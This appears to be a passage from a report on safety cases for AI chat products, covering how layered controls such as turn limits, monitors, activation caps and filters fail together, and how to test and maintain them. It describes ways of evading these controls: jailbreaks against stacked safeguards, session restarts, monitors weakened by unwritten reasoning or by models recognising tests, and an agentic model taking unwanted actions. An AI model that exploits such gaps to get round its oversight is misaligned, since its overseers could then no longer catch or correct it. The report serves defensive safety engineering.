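Even low dependence removes almost a third of the joint credit. The five values of a have no documented basis, so a safety case can use them to test how sensitive its result is to a, but not to justify a number. Yang and Park show how to estimate a from data. If A failed in w trials and both failed in m of those, then a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k)). For eight pairs of actions by students running a simulated reactor, their estimates of a ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each pair had at most 16 trials and at most two joint failures.

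### Measurements on language models

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured joint failures of gates that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. Of 560 test actions that a gate should block, two AI judges each missed 59, or 10.5%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about six of the same actions. They both missed 29, or 5.2%, so each judge missed 49% of the actions the other missed. These results nearly match the invented example above, and Yang and Park's formula gives a dependence of about 0.43. Adding a judge from a different company helped little.

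A layer of 174 text-matching rules combined much better with the judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions, and the rules and one judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. This is plausibly because pattern matching and a language model's judgement go wrong on different actions. However, Yang's data weren't enough to establish independence, and nobody in the test was trying to evade the gates. The rules also missed 53% of one set of actions they weren't written for, mostly in cloud computing and databases.

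Yang also extended the rules, which reduced their miss rate by 20%, but the extension caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through. A company that tested the rules alone would have recorded an improvement, even though the rules and judges together were no safer than before.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked Vicuna-7B, a small and fairly old open model, while it was protected by several safeguards at once, including input filters, probes that read its activations and a cautious system prompt. Without safeguards, their attack got harmful answers to 74% of 100 requests. With six safeguards it still succeeded on 57%, so the six together reduced successful attacks by a factor of only 1.3. Testing each safeguard separately and counting only the requests that beat all of them gave an estimate of 47%. None of the four pairs they tested did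 better than its stronger safeguard alone.

Some requests were easier to get past any of the safeguards. Once Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded with no safeguards, 71% of the association between the safeguards' failures disappeared (excluding a guard classifier that blocked nearly everything). So two controls can fail together without sharing any parts, because the same conversations are hard for both.

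These experiments used single actions and single prompts, and neither included a turn limit or a context reset. Their numbers don't carry over to a chat app, but the results are a good reason not to assume independence there.

### How process engineers look for shared causes

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) uses a separate term for common-cause failure. If c is the chance that a shared cause disables both controls, and q₁ and q₂ are their failure probabilities when it doesn't, the chance that both fail is c + (1 − c)q₁q₂.

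Suppose a faulty app update disables both controls on 2% of demands, and each otherwise fails independently 10% of the time. Both then fail on about 3% of demands, so together they reduce risk by a factor of about 34. If the company cuts each control's independent failure rate to 1%, the factor rises only to about 50, because nearly all the remaining joint failures come from faulty updates. The company would reduce risk more by fixing its release process.

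According to Kenexis, the process-safety standard tells engineers to check whether protections are independent, work in different ways and are physically separate, and whether anything could disable them together. Two sensors with separate connections to the same pipe can still clog at the same time, and one bypass switch can turn off several devices. A backup controller doesn't count as independent because it shares parts and software with the main one, and neither would a second copy of a monitor. Kenexis says two protections that share only a controller's processor can reach a joint factor of 100, but not 1,000.

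Safety studies of real plants have mistakenly multiplied error probabilities as if the checks were independent. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) reviewed safety studies from British fuel depots. At one depot, an operator read a tank's gauge and a colleague confirmed the level by dipping the tank. The study gave each person an error probability of one in 1,000 and multiplied the two to get one in a million. But two people who work together are likely to influence each other, so the second check may have added very little protection.

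Other depots counted low staffing twice, first to argue that few people would be near an explosion and again to argue that an explosion was unlikely to kill anyone. Chambers and Pearson recommend treating each factor as conditional on the ones before it. A chat company would make the same mistake if it took its demand rate from logs recorded with the turn limit on, then divided that rate by the turn limit's factor.

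If two protections share a cause of failure, Primatech advises giving credit to only one of them, and says the cautious choice is to credit the one more likely to fail. That is a sensible default for a chat company that has not tested the protections together.

### What the controls on a chat model share

An unusual language or writing style can defeat several controls at once. An activation cap built from English text may work poorly in other languages, and a monitor trained mostly on English may miss warning signs there too. Suppose 90% of dangerous conversations are in English, where each of two controls fails 5% of the time, and 10% are in other languages, where each fails 55% of the time. Overall, each control fails in 10% of dangerous conversations. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both fail in 3.25% of conversations, rather than the 1% found by multiplying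 the overall rates, and 93% of those joint failures happen outside English. Slang, heavy misspelling or a child's way of writing could have the same effect.

Length may be another shared cause of failure. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 safety classifiers on long contexts. WildGuard and ShieldGemma failed badly, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard held up. The medicine assistant mostly fails after turn 40, so a monitor that also gets worse with length would be weakest when most of those failures happen.

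Several controls may rely on the same drifted model, which may decide whether to end the conversation, write the summary that replaces the history, and interpret notes about earlier warning signs. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, a bulletin from Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes a requirement that addresses this kind of sharing in industrial plants. The control system and the safety system must not share a device whose failure could both create the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, gives the example of a fuel gauge that sticks, so that the tank may overfill without triggering the alarm that reads the same gauge.

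Controls may also run in only one interface. Suppose the medicine company's turn limit and monitor are part of its phone app, but a pharmacy's website uses the same assistant without them. If 3% of dangerous conversations happen on the website, neither control prevents those harms, and the joint factor can't exceed about 33 however well the controls work in the app. The company has to restrict its claim to the app or put the controls on the server that handles both.

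Finally, a user can get around several controls at once by opening a new session. If a turn limit and a monitor each fail on 10% of demands because the same persistent users start over, the joint failure probability is still 10%. Adding a third control that closes the session wouldn't help. A control that works from the first turn of every session might help, and so might a daily limit that counts turns across sessions.

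### How one control can change another

The formula for joint failure assumes that both controls act on the same conversation, but one control often changes the conversation before the next one acts on it. The probability that the second control fails, given that the first has failed, must therefore be measured in a test with both running.

Claude ends an abusive conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user, and a five-turn limit may close the session first. The user can then start again with a model that has no record of the earlier refusals, and make 20 harmful requests over four sessions without Claude ending any of them. If a company measured the benefit of conversation ending in sessions without a turn limit, it can't claim that benefit for a product with a five-turn limit.

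A longer limit makes this less likely, but the two controls may still prevent the same harms. In the medicine example, the turn limit leaves 19 harms a day, 10 from before turn 40 and nine from users who restart. The monitor needs time to see a pattern. If it stops only two of the 10 early harms, and the users who restart after the turn limit also restart after the monitor closes their session, 17 harms a day remain, a joint factor of 5.9 instead of 13. The monitor alone fails on 40% of demands, but it fails on 89% of those that get past the turn limit (17 of 19).

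The company would do better to choose a second control that catches the harms the first one misses. Suppose a check on each reply catches seven of the 10 early harms but only 30 of the 90 late ones. Alone, it reduces harms by a factor of 1.6. If nobody restarts, adding it to the turn limit leaves three harms a day. That is a reduction by a factor of 33, about twice what multiplying the two controls' separate factors would predict. Dependence between controls can therefore also increase the credit they get together, provided the company has measured it.

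A monitor that scores the whole session needs the history that a context reset erases. Suppose its risk score starts at zero and rises by 0.04 a turn in a conversation that is going wrong, and the monitor acts when the score reaches 0.6. Without resets, it would act at turn 15. If the app clears the context every ten turns and the score restarts as well, the score never gets above 0.4 and the monitor never acts.

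The monitor can avoid this by keeping its own record outside the model's context, but then it may end a conversation because of drift that the reset has already removed. After a reset, the score should probably still include what the user has disclosed, while signs of the model's own drift could start again from zero. The company would have to test whether the monitor can separate the two, because a user's growing delusion and a model's growing agreement with it are hard to tell apart.

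No published experiment seems to have tested whether activation capping changes how often a model ends conversations. A cap might keep the model alert enough to notice that something is wrong and leave, or it might make the model behave more like a patient professional who stays.

The closest evidence comes from Ensign and colleagues, who tested versions of Qwen3-8B with the activation direction associated with refusing removed. With some ways of offering the exit, estimated exits without a refusal rose from 3% to as much as 31%. But when the software asked the model directly whether it wanted to leave, exits fell in two of the three altered versions. The experiment shows that changing activations can raise or lower exit rates substantially, although removing a refusal direction is a different intervention from setting a minimum for activations along the Assistant Axis. A safety case for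 a capped model therefore shouldn't use an exit rate measured without the cap.

### Testing the controls together

Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, tells operators in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* to test individual components before the integrated system. A chat company should likewise run the same set of starting situations with no controls, then with each control alone, and then with all of them together. With four controls, this takes six test groups. Testing every combination would take 16, so the company can instead add just the pairs it expects to interact.

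The arms should share starting situations and user goals but not fixed transcripts, because a fixed transcript can't show how a control changes the conversation. A simulated user needs to be able to argue, leave, paste in old text, edit a message or open a new session. Each simulation should also cover a whole day, so that daily limits and repeated restarts can take effect. The company can use its logs to compare how often simulated and real users restart. The assistant should write all its own replies, since earlier replies from a different model can inflate exit rates.

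The table shows invented results for 2,000 simulated users per arm, all in situations where bad advice is likely.

| Controls running | Users who got bad advice in a day | Sessions | Factor per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Turn limit | 160 | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| Monitor | 200 | 3,000 | 2.0 |
| Activation cap | 280 | 2,000 | 1.4 |
| Turn limit and monitor | 105 | 5,000 | 3.8 |
| All three | 100 | 5,000 | 4.0 |

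Joint credit is the number of users harmed with no controls divided by the number harmed with all of them, 400/100 = 4. Multiplying the controls' separate factors would give about 7. Activation capping has a factor of 1.4 on its own, but adding it to the other two controls prevents only five more cases, which could easily be chance. The joint credit is also uncertain, with a 95% range of about 3.2 to 4.9, so a cautious company would claim 3.

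The share of sessions with bad advice falls from 20% to 2%, an apparent tenfold reduction, but here too the company should count harmed users per day instead. It should also count harmful replies per user, because someone who restarts may get the same bad advice three times.

The arm with no controls matters as much as the others because it shows which attacks would have failed anyway. In a second experiment, on Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that one probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because nearly all the blocked prompts would have failed without it. They also ran each attack three times. On Llama 2, the first two runs seemed to support a clear conclusion about which safeguards failed together, but the third overturned it. A company should repeat each starting situation several times and treat the repeats as one cluster when it calculates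 its margin of error.

A safety case also has to define in advance what counts as a failure. Some of the gates in Yang's study could send an action to a human reviewer, and five of the study's conclusions changed depending on whether doing so counted as stopping the action. In a chat app, a flag for later review should count as a failure.

The same runs should include harmless conversations. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full set of seven safeguards refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Adding up the false alarms from separate tests would have missed those 23.

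The company should run separate test arms for determined users, in which an attacker knows about every control and tries to beat them all together. It should use more than one kind of attack, because the results can depend on the method. The guard classifier in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests let through 3% of attacks from one automated method and 19% from another that used far fewer attempts.

Real users can provide some of this evidence, but a company shouldn't switch off all its controls just to get a baseline. It can instead add a new control for randomly chosen accounts and measure how much it adds to the controls already running. Suppose the medicine company has its turn limit on, with 19 harms a day, and gives half of its accounts the monitor for four weeks. The half without the monitor would have about 266 harms. If multiplication were right, the half with it would have about 106. With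 the overlap described above, that half would have about 238, and chance alone could explain the difference from 266. In that case, the company still couldn't say whether the monitor helped, but it would know that the factor of 13 was wrong.

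## Stating the claim and keeping it true after release

A joint test gives the factor for one product with one set of settings. After release, the company will change those settings and replace the model, and it may sell the model through other products. Runtime controls are so easy to add or remove that it isn't obvious how much of a safety case should depend on them.

### The product or the model

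One view, which might be called the system view, is that a safety case concerns the product people use, so any control shown to work should count. The model view is that the case has to rest mostly on the model's own dispositions (what it tends to do with no outside control), because someone may relax a control, get around it or leave it out.

A safety case about the whole system fits what users experience. Claude Fable 5 did far better in the suicide and self-harm tests with the chat app's system prompt than without it, so a safety case about the model alone would be wrong for the app's users. A company would also get no credit in such a case for adding a control, however much harm it prevented.

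A control can work perfectly when tested and still not be running everywhere it is supposed to. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers were missing from contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Tests of the classifiers during those eleven months could have found nothing wrong. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's disclosures, Anthropic retroactively changed its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after it found the gap, though the rating went no higher than "low". Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, but any argument that assumed the classifiers covered all use was wrong for most of a year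 before anyone noticed.

A gap like this can remove most of the risk reduction credited to a control. If a filter stops 90% of the dangerous requests it sees, but 30% of dangerous requests never reach it, then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of them get through. The filter reduces successful dangerous requests by a factor of about 2.7, instead of the factor of 10 it would achieve if it saw every request.

The model view has a long precedent in engineering, where inherent safety means removing a hazard and added safety means guarding against it. A plant that stores a hundred tonnes of a toxic gas may do as well on an ordinary day as a plant that stores one tonne, but it can release far more if its valves fail. Engineers generally try to shrink the hazard first and then add protections against what remains. By the same reasoning, a model that rarely tells people to stop their medicine is safer on every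 website that uses it, whether or not the site has a turn limit.

A trained disposition gives weaker assurance than the absence of a gas, though. Any capable chat model can write "stop taking it", and training only makes that sentence less likely, perhaps only in situations like the ones it covered. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is describing work at Anthropic, which relies on such training and has no obvious reason to play it down.

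In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, for example, researchers trained one version of a model on documents about AI systems behaving well and another on documents about AI systems behaving badly. They then put both through the later training that teaches a model to reason, and the effects of the documents tended to disappear. The two versions did not score substantially differently on realistic chat and agent tests. These are early results for one model, and OpenAI still hopes other variants of the method will carry over better.

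Dispositions are also hard to measure. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. If so, a model's good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary users. A turn counter avoids this problem because it closes the session whether or not the model suspects a test. To satisfy the model view, the medicine company would need a model that gives the bad advice a tenth as often as its present one, and would have to show that this reduction holds in products it has never seen.

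### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on capability, disposition and controls. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm from milder misalignment.

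In October, three researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based that judgement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

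The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it redacted nothing. Such a review can't establish how good the safeguards are. It's informative mainly because readers who accepted the conclusion did so for a reason that isn't the main one in either the system view or the model view.

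Limited capability comes closest to inherent safety in the engineers' sense, because a model that can't carry out a plan can't do so through any interface. But this protection doesn't last, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after that date.

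Nor does this argument help the medicine company. Its model is already quite capable of writing one harmful sentence.

For a chat product, the system view seems right that the main claim should cover the product as people use it, and the model view seems right that a second claim should state how the product behaves with each control off. How far the company should rely on its controls then depends on how much harm an outage would cause. A day without the turn limit would be bad for users of the medicine app, but the company could find the fault and fix it. If the harm were serious help with a biological weapon, one undetected day might be too many, and a safety case that depended on the controls running every day would be much harder to defend.

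### A claim for the medicine app

Suppose the company runs two controls, the cut-off at turn 40 and the check on each reply. Of the 100 users a day who would otherwise get the bad advice, the cut-off alone leaves 19, made up of 10 early cases and nine users who restart. The reply check catches seven of the 10 early cases and, if it does as well after a restart as it does late in a long session, three of the nine. That leaves nine users a day. The company could write:

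> Averaged over any 30 days, at up to a million conversations a day, the assistant advises no more than 15 users a day to stop a prescribed medicine without first asking the prescriber. This claim covers English text conversations in the phone app, using model version 4.1 with system prompt 12. Sessions close after 40 turns, and every regenerated reply counts as a turn. The reply check runs before the user sees the reply. Memory and file uploads are off. The claim covers adults who are not trying to obtain this advice. It does not cover the pharmacy website, other languages, or users who set out to defeat the controls. It expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if any of these settings changes.

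The claim counts users, so a restart can't make the results look better. The figure is 15 rather than nine because the company estimated nine from tests and has to allow for error.

The medicine app's claim needs an exact version number because a weaker model may well know less about medicines and give worse advice. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes an earlier claim with a looser boundary, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". That wording makes sense where the danger is too much ability, since a weaker model should be safer.

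Outsiders also need the settings to repeat the tests. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic now advises developers to document their test configurations for this reason, and to report statistical uncertainty.

The companion claim gives the same count with each control off and everything else unchanged:

| Controls running | Users who get the bad advice each day | Extra users for each day in this state |
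|---|---|---|
| Cut-off and reply check | 9 | 0 |
| Cut-off only | 19 | 10 |
| Reply check only | 63 | 54 |
| Neither | 100 | 91 |

The company would add a margin to each of these expected numbers, as it did for the main claim. It can get the numbers from the on-and-off tests described earlier and from logs that predate the controls, so no real user has to lose protection.

The companion figures also show how long the controls can be off before the main claim becomes false. At nine users a day, the app has 270 cases in 30 days, and the claim allows 450, which leaves room for 180 more. Three days without the cut-off would add 162, so a fourth day would break the claim. The reply check could be off for 18 days without breaking it. If both controls failed together, two days would break it. The company should therefore worry most about faults that disable both, such as a bad app update, and should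 be able to detect and reverse one within a day.

Someone who licenses the model for another product can also use the companion claim. Without it, they might assume that "no more than 15 users a day" describes the model they are licensing.

### Five ways that credit lapses

The company should decide before release which changes will mean a control no longer counts in the safety case, because once a change is ready to launch, everyone involved has an incentive to think it's harmless.

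| Change | Evidence to renew | When to withdraw credit |
|---|---|---|
| The company raises the turn limit | Per-turn risk over the added turns, and restarts at the new limit | The limit on the server is higher than the one in the claim |
| The company adds memory | Harm after restarts, and a comparison with truly fresh sessions, on accounts with a long history | Memory is on for any account the claim covers |
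| The company or its supplier updates the model | Per-turn risk, the settings of every control that depends on the model, and the joint test | The running version differs from the one in the claim |
| The company sells the model through another interface | A joint test with that interface's controls and users | A scripted session there passes turn 40, or some replies skip the check |
| The company releases the weights | Behaviour with every control off, including after other people retrain the model | On release, or on discovering a theft |

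Withdrawing credit means using a factor of 1 for the control until the new evidence arrives. The company can then check the companion figure to see whether the claim still holds. If it doesn't, the company needs a fallback it has already tested, such as a shorter limit or a version of the app that refers all questions about stopping a medicine to a pharmacist.

**A higher turn limit** is the change a company should most expect, since Bing's session cap rose sixfold in less than four months. Suppose the medicine company raises its limit from 40 turns to 60, and 50 of the 90 late cases come between those turns. Sixty cases a day then happen before the cut-off, and another four happen after restarts if a tenth of users still restart. With the cut-off alone, the total rises from 19 to 64 and the factor falls from 5.3 to 1.6. The company can use simulated users to measure the risk in turns 41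 to 60 before raising the limit. The trigger is easy to automate, because a program can compare the server's setting with the number in the claim every hour.

The credit for a cut-off assumes that a new session starts afresh, but memory weakens that assumption because saved notes can carry the user's mistaken view into the new session. A company could easily miss this effect if it tests only new accounts, which have no notes yet. It needs to test accounts with months of notes, or simulated histories of the same length. If only some users have memory on, the company can withdraw credit for their accounts and keep it for the rest. A different team will often launch the memory feature and may not know that the safety case depends on its absence.

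A turn limit can lose its credit after an update, even if the new model is safer on its own. Suppose the new model causes 50 cases a day instead of 100, but 25 of them come before turn 40. If a tenth of the later 25 still happen through restarts, the turn limit alone leaves 27 or 28 cases a day, compared with 19 under the old model, so the product has become more dangerous.

Activation capping is tied even more closely to the weights, since the developer computes both the axis and the floor from one model's activations. Suppose the floor is 5. In the old model, ordinary replies had projections near 5 and drifted replies fell well below. In the new model, ordinary replies score 9 on the old axis and drifted replies score 6. The cap would never act, and its log would show no values below the floor, just as it does when the cap is working. The developer has to build a new axis, set a new floor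 and repeat the tests with the cap on and off.

An update can also make monitors less effective. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the written reasoning has less information to use.

General test scores may not reveal any of this. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were less resistant to jailbreaks. It also adjusted how they refuse high-risk requests. These details come from passages of OpenAI's system card that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A company that rents its model should ask the supplier to keep the version fixed. If the supplier retires that version, the credit ends on the day of the switch, even if the medicine company changed nothing.

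Developers sometimes sell one model with different protections on purpose. For example, thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* explains that Claude Mythos 5.2 is Claude Fable 5.2 with more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A safety case can account for this by naming the product it covers, so the danger comes from interfaces that nobody has listed.

The best protection against this is probably to compare the number of replies the model's servers record generating with the number the reply check records examining. If the first number is larger, some replies are reaching people unchecked. Anthropic's 133 million unfiltered chats over eleven months come to about 400,000 a day, a gap that a daily comparison would very likely have revealed.

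Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can run it with no turn limit, monitor or activation cap, and the developer can't add one later. Every runtime control then permanently has a factor of 1. The only remaining safeguards are the model's dispositions and the limits of its abilities, and other people can change both with further training. The model view is therefore correct for open-weight models.

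After a company releases a model's weights, its own app keeps its controls, and the claim for ordinary users may still hold. But attackers can now study a private copy without bans or daily limits. If the company has claimed that the controls give any protection against determined users, it has to test that claim again with attackers who have the weights.

### Changes that no setting records

The way people use a model can change while its settings stay the same. Users may learn to restart conversations, or a news story may bring in thousands of people with a new worry about one drug. A safety case therefore needs regular checks as well as checks triggered by changes to the settings.

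Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In a June progress report, METR (2026) considers periodically assessing a whole company much more promising for misalignment risk than assessing one model at its release. Three months between reports may be too long for a chat app with a million conversations a day. In the earlier example, the share of users who got the advice by restarting rose from 10% to 40% within six months.

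The medicine company could count cases every week. It expects about 63, and its claim allows 105. If it investigates whenever the count reaches 80, chance alone would trigger an investigation in roughly one week in fifty, while a true rate at the claim's limit would almost always trigger one. If it graded only a tenth of conversations, it would find about six cases in a normal week and ten or eleven at the limit, a difference that chance could easily hide.

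The company can't use its reply check to count the users harmed. The nine harmed each day are those whose bad replies the check let through, so the count would be zero. The company needs a different grader, ideally one whose grades a pharmacist has compared with their own on a few hundred real replies, and it has to adjust the count for the cases this grader also misses.

### Pausing and testing again

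A company also has to be willing to act when a trigger is met. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can stop it. It then tested the new safeguards and restored limited access.

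OpenAI concluded that tests should match the range and length of real use, partly because its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which a short test wouldn't show. Besides testing up to turn 40, the medicine company has to run some tests across three sessions, because someone who restarts the app twice in an evening may have 120 turns on the same subject. Anthropic gives similar advice in Ryan's report, using the example of a model that handles the first message well but responds badly by the fifth, though a five-turn test would still miss nearly everything that worries the medicine company.

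OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It published no counts, so outsiders can't calculate a factor for the improvement. OpenAI also acknowledges that a replay doesn't always lead to the same misbehaviour, so the medicine company should run each replay with the new control on and off. The company should also set some incidents aside while it designs the control. Otherwise the control may stop only the failures the company has already seen.

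Limited access keeps the harm small during a retest but slows the collection of evidence. If the company restores long sessions for 1% of its accounts, it can expect only about one dangerous conversation a day. At that rate, it would need about a month to collect the 29 trials without a failure that support a factor of ten. Staged conversations can supply those trials within a day or two. The company could still use the month of limited access to measure how often real users restart.
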